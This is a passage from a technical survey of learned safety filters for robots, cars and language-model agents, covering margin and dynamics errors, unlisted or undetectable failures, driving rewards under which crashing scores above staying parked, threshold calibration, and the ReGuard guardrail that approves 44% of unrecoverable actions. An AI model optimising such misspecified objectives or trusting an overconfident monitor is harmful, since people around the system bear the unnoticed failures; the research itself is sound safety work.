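Safety values are often flat because each one is the minimum of the margins ahead, so all the states that lead to the same bottleneck have the same value. For example, a boat drifting down a wide river towards a bridge can steer but can't stop, and the opening under the bridge is 60 cm wider than the boat. At best the boat will pass with 30 cm to spare on each side, so every point upstream from which it can still line up has a value of 0.3 m, whether the bridge is 100 m away or 5 km. If each pier stands 40 cm further into the opening than the map shows, the correct value at all those points is −0.1 m. The value has changed by only 0.4 m, as the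 bound requires, but kilometres of river have gone from safe to unsafe.

A 0.4 m buffer would have caught this, because 0.3 is less than 0.4, but it would also have closed the river to the boat if the map had been right.

A similar jump can occur when the error is in the system's parameters. *Hausdorff Continuity of Region of Attraction Boundary Under Parameter Variation* (2020) studies the set of states from which a disturbed system settles back to normal. It gives an example where the boundary of this set moves discontinuously as a parameter changes, and conditions that rule out such jumps.

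Where the value is steep, an error moves the boundary less. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) points out that the usual reach-avoid value can jump between neighbouring states. Where it jumps from −1 to 1, an error smaller than 1 doesn't move the boundary. Nakamura and colleagues proved a bound on how steep V can be, which guarantees that a buffer of ε keeps the system at least ε/L_V away from the unsafe set. The bound doesn't limit how far an error can move the boundary, which depends on how shallow V can be.

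### Three mistakes about the same car

In the car-and-wall example, we can exactly compare the effects of moving the boundary, redefining failure and misjudging the brakes. The table shows, for each case, the distance from the wall below which the car can no longer avoid failure.

| Speed | Original | Wall 1 m nearer | Only impacts above 2 m/s count | Brakes give 4 m/s², not 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
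| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.5 m | 2.1 m | 3.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 11 m | 9.6 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 41 m | 39.6 m | 50 m |

Moving the wall by 1 m moves the unsafe set by 1 m at every speed, because V = d − v²/(2a) changes by the same amount as d. A 1 m buffer therefore covers the error.

The second change removes low-speed collisions from the failure set but leaves the filter nearly the same. Under full braking, the car reaches the wall at a speed of √(v² − 2ad), which is 2 m/s or less when d is at least (v² − 4)/(2a). At 10 m/s that distance is 9.6 m, only 40 cm less than under the original definition, because a car entering the wall at 2 m/s would, in the model, stop 40 cm past its surface. For any car moving faster than 2 m/s, the new definition is the same as moving the wall back 40 cm.

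The weak brakes do the most damage, even though the margin ℓ = d is still correct in every state, so ε is zero. At 10 m/s, a filter with a 1 m buffer, sized for errors in the wall's position, would start braking 11 m from the wall, and the impact speed would be about 3.5 m/s. At 20 m/s, it would start braking at 41 m, and the impact speed would be about 8.5 m/s. No fixed buffer is large enough for every speed, because the error in stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

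### Why errors in the dynamics add up

An error in the margin enters the safety value once, at the worst moment of the path, while an error in the dynamics enters at every moment. If the brakes really give 5 m/s², the car's value stays constant under full braking. If they give 4 m/s², the value falls at v/5 metres per second, which is 2 m/s at first and less as the car slows. By the time the car stops, it has lost 2.5 m of value, matching the table.

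*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) builds a buffer for this kind of error. It adapts *DeepReach*, which penalises values that are too high and too low equally, to aim for a value that is pessimistic by a rate ε, measured in value per unit of time. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never lies above the true value, and lies at most ετ below it when τ is the time remaining. They also prove that a value meeting their target remains conservative if the model's error in the value's rate of change is at most ε. Protecting against a persistent model error therefore requires a larger margin the further ahead the filter looks.

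They tested the second result on simulated chases between two aircraft in which the pursuer was faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed. With ε at 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10, the collision rate stayed roughly level until the fractional change in speed was about equal to ε, and then rose. With ε at zero, collisions rose almost as quickly as with *DeepReach*. The overlap between the learned unsafe set and the true one fell roughly in proportion to ε.

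Training for caution worked better than adding a plain buffer to the value. In the three-variable version of the chase, with the correct dynamics and a pursuer flying straight at the evader, the method of Givens and colleagues avoided all collisions from starting states known to be safe. Raising the threshold on the older methods also eliminated collisions, but those filters then intervened 60% to 80% more often. Both approaches still require a rough estimate of how wrong the model or the value can be.

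### Failures that nobody listed

A missing failure mode is also an error in the margin, so the bound still applies, but ε is no longer small. If m(s) is the distance to a cyclist, the correct margin is min{ℓ(s), m(s)}. Suppose the car touches the cyclist 40 m from the wall. The designer's margin is 40 m and the correct one is 0, so the buffer would have to be at least 40 m, and larger still on a longer road. A designer who hasn't thought of cyclists also can't estimate the error.

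Optimisation makes this worse. Suppose the car has to pass between the wall and the cyclist, with 2 m of width to spare. A policy that maximises the distance to the wall leaves all 2 m on the wall's side and none on the cyclist's, so the action that the filter rates safest may be to steer into the cyclist. Adding a buffer for the wall can also increase the danger, since requiring 1.5 m on that side leaves at most 0.5 m on the other.

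*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximises a function that increases with some of these attributes and ignores the rest. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could still reduce it to increase an attribute that the function includes, so the optimisation would not have settled.

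That outcome might be tolerable if the lowest possible value were not very low, and their second theorem describes when it is intolerable. Suppose that, for every level of overall utility, the achievable states that reach it form a closed and bounded set, so that endless gains in one attribute can't make up for endless losses in another. Then, if an ignored attribute can fall far enough, optimisation takes overall utility below any given level. They show that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the result to hold for every incomplete objective.

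A safety filter doesn't fit this model perfectly, because only its fallback policy maximises the value. Clipping the margin also weakens the effect. If the car gains nothing from being more than 0.5 m from the wall, the margin doesn't reward the learner for taking the remaining 1.5 m from the cyclist, but it doesn't penalise it for doing so either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping unmentioned attributes close to their starting values, or letting people revise the objective as the robot works. A more accurate world model doesn't help. Wang and colleagues point out that planning can fail if the criterion for judging plans leaves out a hazard, even when the model predicts every physical consequence correctly.

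### Failures the sensors can't show

Sometimes the designer has listed the failure and labelled it correctly, but the robot can't detect it. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this with heat, which an infrared camera shows directly and an ordinary colour camera mostly doesn't.

Kim and colleagues simulated a small vehicle that can drive onto a round hot plate. It warms up on the plate, cools twice as fast off it, and fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the colour images, overheating becomes visible only after the vehicle has left the plate. They trained two latent safety filters on the same 4,000 random drives, one with colour images only and one with infrared images as well.

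The vehicle then started on the plate, cool and at rest. The filter with both kinds of image drove it off before it overheated, while the colour-only filter kept it there. In the colour-only filter's world model, failure appears only when the vehicle leaves the plate, so staying looks like the safest policy, even though it only keeps the failure from appearing in the model and does nothing to prevent it.

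Ordinary accuracy figures barely revealed the fault. The colour-only model's latent state still classified about 90% of test states correctly, compared with 98% for the model with both cameras. A buffer can't fix the fault, because a higher threshold only makes the filter intervene sooner, and its action is still to stay on the plate.

In the hardware version, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hot plate and could lift the pan to avoid overheating the wax. Kim and colleagues trained on 180 recordings, which they labelled automatically as failures when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. They also tried a third filter, which received only colour images but whose world model was trained to predict the infrared images. They ran 20 trials with each filter.

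| Images the filter receives | Images the model learned to predict | Lifted the pan | Infrared brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The third filter learned what to do from the extra training, so the robot needs the infrared camera only while its designers collect data. But the filter didn't learn when to act. It intervened earlier, and at much more variable temperatures, than the filter that used infrared images, because training on another sensor can't add information that the colour image lacks.

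In another experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A model given only colour images could recognise a spill afterwards but often gave it a low probability beforehand. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor predicted spills better. Kim and colleagues used recorded spills to set each filter's cut-off so that the filter would let through about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. The cut-off was a predicted spill probability of 0.24 with touch and 0.02 without.

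In 50 trials with a full bottle, both filters let the arm pour 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%. A stricter threshold can thus make up for poor prediction, provided the robot has a harmless fallback such as holding still, but the colour-only filter's stricter threshold also blocked most of the harmless movements.

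### Situations outside the training data

A world model can also fail because its training data doesn't include the outcomes of some actions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which a simulated car must avoid a region that it never entered in the recordings. For actions that would take the car into that region, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A safety value learned from such predictions is too high where the training data is most lacking.

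Their remedy is to count ignorance as a failure. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree, beyond the randomness that each network expects. If u is this disagreement and c is a threshold, the new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(c − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling constant. This is the usual minimum for combining failures, with "the model doesn't know" added to the list. The filter therefore also steers away from states that lead to unfamiliar territory.

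In one test, a car had to stay within 0.6 of a centre line. The filter was trained on 1,000 drives that all stayed within this limit, so the data contained no failures, yet it correctly identified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. But raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter identified from 95% to 43%.

A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the outcomes from 1,000 starting positions. The third filter uses a simpler measure of disagreement that doesn't separate ignorance from ordinary randomness.

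| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and simple disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and ignorance | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Treating unfamiliar situations as failures removed a third of the remaining failures, but the filter intervened about five times as often. The simpler measure prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues also trained a filter on successful recordings alone, so every failure counted as unfamiliar. That filter failed 28% of the time, which suggests that unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for examples of failure in a complicated task.

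This remedy covers unlisted failures only if they look unfamiliar. If the recordings contain many near misses with cyclists that nobody has labelled as dangerous, the model will predict them confidently and the filter will allow them. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations, and that their separate set of networks may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

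### Predictions that are confidently wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed such a case in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction networks had all learned the same slower motion, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Another existing filter adjusts its threshold by comparing the learned value with its training target. It failed too, because both numbers came from the same wrong model.

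Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, they compare the latent state that the model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera image. Recent errors determine a radius q, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state:

V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z within distance q of ẑ

Unlike the earlier buffer, which was an amount of value, this one is a distance between states, so it lowers the value a lot where V is steep and hardly at all where it is flat. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

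In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed its images, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar. The new filter finished the task most often and was much safer than the two filters that didn't account for unfamiliarity.

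They also tested four filters on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying successful and failed throws over 480 runs. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan, both the new filter and that of Seo and colleagues prevented many failures. When the camera images arrived ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. The replayed commands didn't react to what the filter did, so these runs don't show whether a robot could have carried on with its task after the filter intervened.

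Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without a formal guarantee of safety. It can respond only to errors that have already happened, which is enough for a slippery zone that the car enters some way before the obstacle. It wouldn't help the car with weak brakes, because the model's predictions are correct and the radius stays small until the car brakes. The first error appears when the filter starts to brake 10 m from the wall, and by then the car needs 12.5 m to stop.

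## Setting the threshold and testing the encoding

A trial stop on an empty road would have revealed the car's weak brakes before they caused a crash. Other faults need different tests, and it makes sense to run the quickest ones first, because checking a margin by hand takes minutes, while retraining a network or collecting real failures can take weeks.

### Hand-picked states and recorded drives

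The simplest test is to compute the margin for states whose outcome is obvious. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained a car to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. They treat the car and the obstacle as rectangles, each 5 m long and 3 m wide, and measure the gap between them along the direction of each side, counting overlap as a negative gap. The rectangles are apart if any of these gaps is positive, so with the signs used here the margin is the largest gap.

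| Position of the obstacle's centre | Gap along the road (m) | Gap across the road (m) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m ahead | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 m to the side | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 m ahead and 2 m to the side | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4.5 m ahead, obstacle turned by 90° | 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 |

Only the third row is a collision. As with the box-shaped obstacles earlier, code that mistakenly took the smallest gap would report a collision in every row. The last row tests the angle. If the code treated 90 as radians, the margin would be −0.38, which wrongly indicates a collision. The other rows can't reveal that mistake because their angle is zero, which is the same in degrees and radians.

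The next step is to score whole recordings and compare their ranking with a person's ranking of the same recordings. A crash should score below a near miss, and a near miss below a wide pass. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that driving rewards that only penalise collisions fail this test, because they score a near miss the same as a safe drive.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. Let X be the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y the number tied only by the person. The coefficient is

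(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a reversed order. In the example of the crash, the near miss and the wide pass, a reward that only penalises collisions orders two pairs correctly but ties the near miss with the wide pass, so it scores 2/√6, or 0.82. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the score.

In a study with 11 practitioners, participants picked a reward that led to good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people used it to tune rewards themselves. Their policies succeeded more often, and they reported a 30% lower workload. But the coefficient weights every pair equally, so confusing a crash with a near miss counts no more than confusing two safe drives. It also covers only the recordings that someone chose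 to compare.

### What a reward implies about crashing

A reward can rank a crash below a parked car and still favour a dangerous driver over a parked car. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, test for this with an *indifference point*. They compute the total reward G for three trips: one that arrives, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They then find the probability p of arriving at which driving and parking score the same:

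G(parked) = p G(arrives) + (1 − p) G(crashes)

One of Knox and colleagues' examples is a 2018 reward for crossing a junction. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for arriving. They assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car stays still until the 20-second time limit.

| Trip | Steps | Step penalties | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
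| Arrives | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Solving −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) gives p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as fewer than 16.5% of trips end in a crash. At that rate, the car completes about 5.1 trips per crash. A crossing is about 20 m long, so the car drives 0.11 km per collision, counting half a crossing for the trip that ends in the crash.

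Numbers that seem unrelated to safety also affect the result. The same study used a 60-second limit for junctions with a blocked view. With that limit and everything else unchanged, parking scores −3 and the indifference point falls to about 0.05 km per collision.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and could do the calculation for nine. In seven of the nine, including one for a racing game, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked, so no crash rate would make parking the better choice. The junction reward was one of the other two. The remaining reward was the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. They estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 goes about 2,000 times as far between collisions.

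The figure of 1.02 km depends on how fast the car is going when it crashes. The penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), and Knox and colleagues used the average speed of 1.35 m/s. At a speed near zero, the result would be 0.2 km. (The total that they print for the crash, −515.71, leaves out the speed term, but their final result includes it.)

For the junction reward to be as strict as the drunk teenager benchmark of about 2,000 km per collision, the penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. A learner facing such a large penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. Massiani and colleagues' sufficient penalty doesn't resolve this problem, because it assumes that the car can avoid failure with certainty.

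The indifference-point calculation matters for margins when the learner averages over chance. By the earlier formula, a learner using a margin of plus or minus one accepts any state with a failure probability up to 50%. A worst-case value has no indifference point, because any possible crash makes it negative.

### Driving rewards since the audit

No one seems to have repeated the audit on the same scale, but recent papers give enough detail to do the calculation. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car gets +1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for a collision, which doesn't end the episode. A car that crashes once and still arrives therefore scores 0.25, while one that never moves scores 0. If a test ended the trip at the crash, the car would score −0.75, and the test would not show that crashing can score higher than staying still.

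*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also gives +1 for reaching the goal, but it subtracts α + 0.1v for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s with α at its maximum of 3, the penalty is 4. If these are the only two terms, driving scores higher on average than parking as long as fewer than one trip in five ends in a crash.

Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint and subtract C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is speed in m/s and C is between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s and C = 1, the penalty is 2, so a car that passes eight waypoints and then crashes gets the same total reward as a parked car. Sisask et al. vary C to simulate different kinds of drivers, and the policy receives C as an input. A reviewer should therefore do this calculation for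 the value of C that the policy will receive in its planned use.

These rewards are for simulated traffic, and the sums show only which behaviour scores higher, not what the trained cars do. But the sums suggest that the problem persists. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) also complain in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that driving rewards are often ill-defined and have long treated safety as only a penalty for collisions.

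### Changing the margin and retraining

The remaining tests need a trained network. One is to change the margin without changing the failure set, retrain, and check whether the learned safe set changes. The exact safe set would stay the same, so any change comes from the learning method.

| Change | Likely cause if the safe set moves |
|---|---|
| Multiply the whole margin by 10 | A learning rate or threshold that suited the old scale |
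| Clip large distances | Discounting or averaging, which lets a large safe margin outweigh a failure |
| Rescale one component | A smooth minimum, or a network that learns the larger component better |
| Raise γ | Failures or targets too many steps away for the old γ |

Whether the set grows or shrinks as γ rises is also informative. When γ is too low, an avoid-only value has false-safe errors, so raising γ should shrink the safe set. In a reach-avoid problem, raising γ should enlarge the set of successful states. Hsu and colleagues saw this growth with the particle that has to pass three obstacles. With a table of 81 by 241 cells, the set started close to the target and grew towards the correct one as γ rose, without including states that would fail. With a neural network, it grew in much the same way, but with some errors near the boundary.

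Rescaling one component of a combined margin is worth trying because it can move the failure boundary. Jiang and colleagues combine a collision margin with a margin that measures how close the car is to skidding out of control. They divide each by a scale factor and join them with a smooth function. In the earlier example of a smooth minimum, two margins of 0.05 combined to −0.02, which counts as a failure. Halving the scale factor of one margin doubles that margin to 0.10 and raises the combined value to 0.003, which no longer counts as a failure.

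Networks also differ from one training run to the next, so a reviewer needs several runs with the original margin for comparison. A planted fault helps test whether the comparison works. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) used planted risks to test an audit that had confirmed none of the risks that learned estimates reported in a set of simple video games. The researchers built a corridor in which the agent chooses at each step between a certain reward and a coin toss with the same average. The audit confirmed 96% to 100% of these planted risks, so the earlier result was not due to an insensitive test. For the car, a reviewer can retrain once with the wall moved by 1 m and check that the comparison shows a 1 m shift.

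If the safe set stays the same across versions of the margin, the learning method is probably sound. The failure set can still be wrong, because every version uses the same one.

### Comparing predictions with rollouts

A *rollout* is a simulated run of the learned policy from a chosen state. Comparing rollout outcomes with the network's predictions gives the error rates. The earlier figures for Hsu and colleagues' two simulated cars and lunar lander come from this comparison, and the table also includes the opposite kind of error. The cars, which are Dubins cars that drive at a constant speed and can only steer, had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one.

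| System | Predicted success, rollout failed | Predicted failure, rollout succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, sharper turns | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, wider turns | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar Lander | 20% | 4% |

A rollout counts as failed here if it hit something or never reached the target, so the first column is not quite a false-safe rate. A reviewer who cares mainly about collisions should count the two outcomes separately.

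Under the usual definition, the first column is a share of the rollouts that failed. Someone using a filter needs to know how often a prediction of success is wrong, which also depends on how common failures are. Suppose the lander's rates hold and 200 of 1,000 rollouts fail. The network wrongly predicts success for 40 of the failures and correctly predicts it for 768 of the other rollouts, so 5% of its predictions of success are wrong. If 800 of the 1,000 fail, 45% of them are wrong. Test states far from the boundary are also easy to classify, so adding more of them makes any network look better.

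The first column may also include states from which a better policy would have succeeded. The second column may miss some errors, but it contains only real ones, because a single successful rollout shows that success was possible.

A successful rollout proves less when the system has an opponent. In the game between two cars, Hsu and colleagues replaced the learned defender with every sequence of ten moves it could make, 59,049 in all. From starting points where the attacker had beaten the learned defender, at least one sequence stopped the attacker 33% of the time, while the result changed only 1.2% of the time from starting points where the attacker had lost. The learned defender was therefore a weak test of the attacker, and simulated wind or traffic can be a weak test too.

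Test results also depend on which failures are counted. Jiang and colleagues tested three versions of their controller with ten random seeds each, and none of them hit the obstacle. But only the full version always got past it and reached the target beyond without leaving the road or turning too far off course. A version that used the current margin as its cost, instead of the safety value, did so 70% of the time. Ten runs without a collision are also weak evidence of safety, since a controller that crashes in 26% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing ten without a crash. Ruling out a 1% crash rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a crash.

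Rollouts in a simulator can't reveal the simulator's errors. If the simulated brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² and the real ones at 4, the predictions can match the rollouts even though the real car would hit the wall.

### Setting the threshold from held-out hazards

Once the error rates are known, a threshold must be set for the value below which the filter activates. The ε buffer requires a bound on the largest error anywhere. Conformal calibration, which AnySafe uses to set its similarity threshold, needs only a sample of failures, but it allows the filter to miss a chosen share of failures.

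Mootz and colleagues describe the procedure for a filter that gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses it if the score is too high. They call an action a *hazard* if it leads to a failure even when a backup policy takes over straight afterwards. The steps are:

- train the filter and leave it unchanged from then on;
- collect n hazards that played no part in the training;
- sort their scores from lowest to highest;
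- multiply the permitted miss rate δ by n + 1, round down to a whole number k, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold;
- refuse every action that scores at or above the threshold.

For a filter based on a safety value, where high numbers are good, the threshold is the k-th highest value among the hazards.

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the old hazards and the next one were equally likely to come in any order. The next hazard's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The filter accepts the hazard only if its score is among the lowest k. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. Since k must be at least 1, n must be at least 1/δ − 1.

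| Permitted miss rate | Fewest hazards needed | Score used with 199 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | tenth lowest |
| 2% | 49 | fourth lowest |
| 1% | 99 | second lowest |
| 0.5% | 199 | lowest |

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets someone might have collected. With 19 calibration hazards at the 5% level, there is a 14% chance that the threshold lets through more than 10% of new hazards. That chance falls below 1% with 199 calibration hazards.

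The guarantee also covers only one decision. If a planner proposes 20 hazards in a day and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 64%.

Exchangeability is easy to break. Successive frames of one spill are nearly identical, so 300 spills provide only 300 hazards, however many frames they contain. Mootz and colleagues therefore took one hazard from each episode. But they calibrated on random actions, and a planner pursuing a goal proposes different ones. They leave that case to future work. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves a related limit on fixed test sets for reward models, which score the output of other AI systems. It constructs four situations in which every measurement on the test data is identical, but the same correction to the reward model improves real performance in some and worsens it in others.

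Calibration does not show how many safe actions the filter refuses. A filter that assigned scores at random would also let through only 5% of hazards, but it would refuse about 95% of safe actions.

### How many safe actions a representation forces a filter to refuse

Some of those refusals are unavoidable, because a filter can't separate situations that look the same in its latent state. To measure how common such situations are, Mootz and colleagues group recorded actions into *cells* with similar latent states and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

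| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 14 |

In this example the overlap is 60%, because 60 of the 100 safe actions are in B, C or D. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse at least this share of safe actions. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe actions in it. Refusing only those cells achieves the minimum. Accepting no hazards at all is a severe requirement. If the filter could miss one hazard in 20, it could accept B and refuse only 30% of safe actions.

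They used the measure to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block is placed at random and is visible only in the camera images. When the filter refuses a push, the ball brakes. In the first design, the filter reads the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. In the second, the labels also help train the world model. In the third, the filter has its own encoder, trained only on the labels. For all three, the permitted miss rate is 2% and the threshold is the eleventh lowest of 598 scores.

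| | World model without labels | World model with labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder cut these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, partly because they stopped the ball before it made any real progress in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

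Mootz and colleagues tested whether each design could detect the block by making 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The same push was safe in one scene of each pair and hazardous in the other. The filter with its own encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs, while the filter built on the world model trained without labels did so in none.

The overlap is useful for comparing designs but doesn't predict the share of safe actions refused. With an overlap of 96%, only 30% of safe actions were refused, because the real filters can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of groups of latent states lowered it to about 85% for the world model without labels and 37% for the separate encoder. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any design.

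Refusals can also have causes other than missing information. A filter that received the exact positions of the ball and the block had all the information it needed, but it still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. The raw positions were presumably harder for its classifier to learn from. The results also come from only one maze and one world model.

### A failure missing from both the margin and the test data

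The filter on the world model without labels met its 2% limit but let through 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The limit covers all hazards together, and most of them involved walls. A designer who knows about the block can calibrate on block hazards separately, which requires at least 49 block hazards at the 2% level.

A designer who doesn't know about a failure gets no warning that the encoding omits it. If the labels had recorded only contact with walls, pushing the ball into the block would count as safe in both training and the tests. Nothing in training would make the separate encoder keep the block's position, and the overlap would no longer count the pushes that confuse the two. Similarly, the car that ignores cyclists can pass every test in this section. The hand-picked states contain no cyclists, the reward has no term for them, rescaling the distance to the wall doesn't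 add one, and a rollout in which the car runs over a cyclist counts as a success if the car stops short of the wall.

Finding such a failure requires a source that doesn't depend on the margin. Knox and colleagues suggest listing everyone the driving affects, including passengers, pedestrians and nearby residents, along with everything that matters to them, and checking the reward against that list. Another source is a record of outcomes that someone else defined. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions and also *disengagements*, when the automatic mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues recommend reading the two together, because a driver who takes over early prevents collisions, which makes the software look safer in the collision record than it is.

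## Margins for language-model outputs and agents

When a language model's text steers a car or fills a shopping cart, the designer can define failure by what happens to the car or the cart. A simulator can then measure a distance or a bill exactly. When the text answers someone's question, any harm usually happens later and out of sight, so the designer has to judge the text itself, and the margin has to come from people's labels.

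### Distances and dollars

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter for language models that act in the world. Most existing filters, called guardrails, classify text and block whatever looks harmful. Blocking a command doesn't help a car that is already heading for an obstacle, because the car stays on course until it gets a different steering command. Their guardrail, ReGuard, therefore learns a safety value and a recovery policy together.

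During training, the simulator calculates the failure margin from the outcome. For driving, the margin is the smallest distance to an obstacle or the edge of the road. For shopping, it is the budget minus the cart total. The guardrail reads only text, such as a description of the car's position or the contents of a web page.

ReGuard is a retrained copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. A language model normally scores every possible next token by how likely it is, but ReGuard's scores estimate the safety value that follows from choosing each token. The car moves only after the model finishes its message, so the discount factor of 0.99 applies once per message. If it applied to every token, 50 tokens of advice would reduce the weight of everything afterwards to 61%.

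Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model's word choices, which keeps the text readable. Pandya and colleagues omitted this penalty because it would shift the zero point of the safety value, and the filter uses that value's sign to decide when to intervene. Instead, they let the learner choose only among the most likely tokens, which together account for 90% of the original model's probability.

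### Steering by multiple choice

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at 10 m/s, and every half second the model chooses left, right or straight on. The car has to pass two round obstacles and reach the end of the road, so this is a reach-avoid problem.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes, given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to match that policy's choices, given text | 81.9% | 16.2% |
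| ReGuard (trained on outcomes, given text) | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts, given text | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The last five models were not trained for the task. Newer models have superseded all of them, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

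The second and fourth rows are more informative because both policies learned from a verdict on one choice at a time. The car reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when the verdict was whether the choice matched the exact-state policy, but in only 44.4% when a language model judged from the description whether the choice was safe. Training therefore did not need to look several steps ahead as long as the verdicts were right, but getting the right verdicts required first solving the problem from outcomes.

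ReGuard was less reliable as a monitor than as a driver. It approved 99% of the actions from which its own recovery policy went on to succeed, but it rejected only 56% of those from which recovery failed, leaving 44% as false-safe errors. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. This probably comes from the network's approximation rather than from discounting, because an exact discounted reach-avoid value errs on the cautious side.

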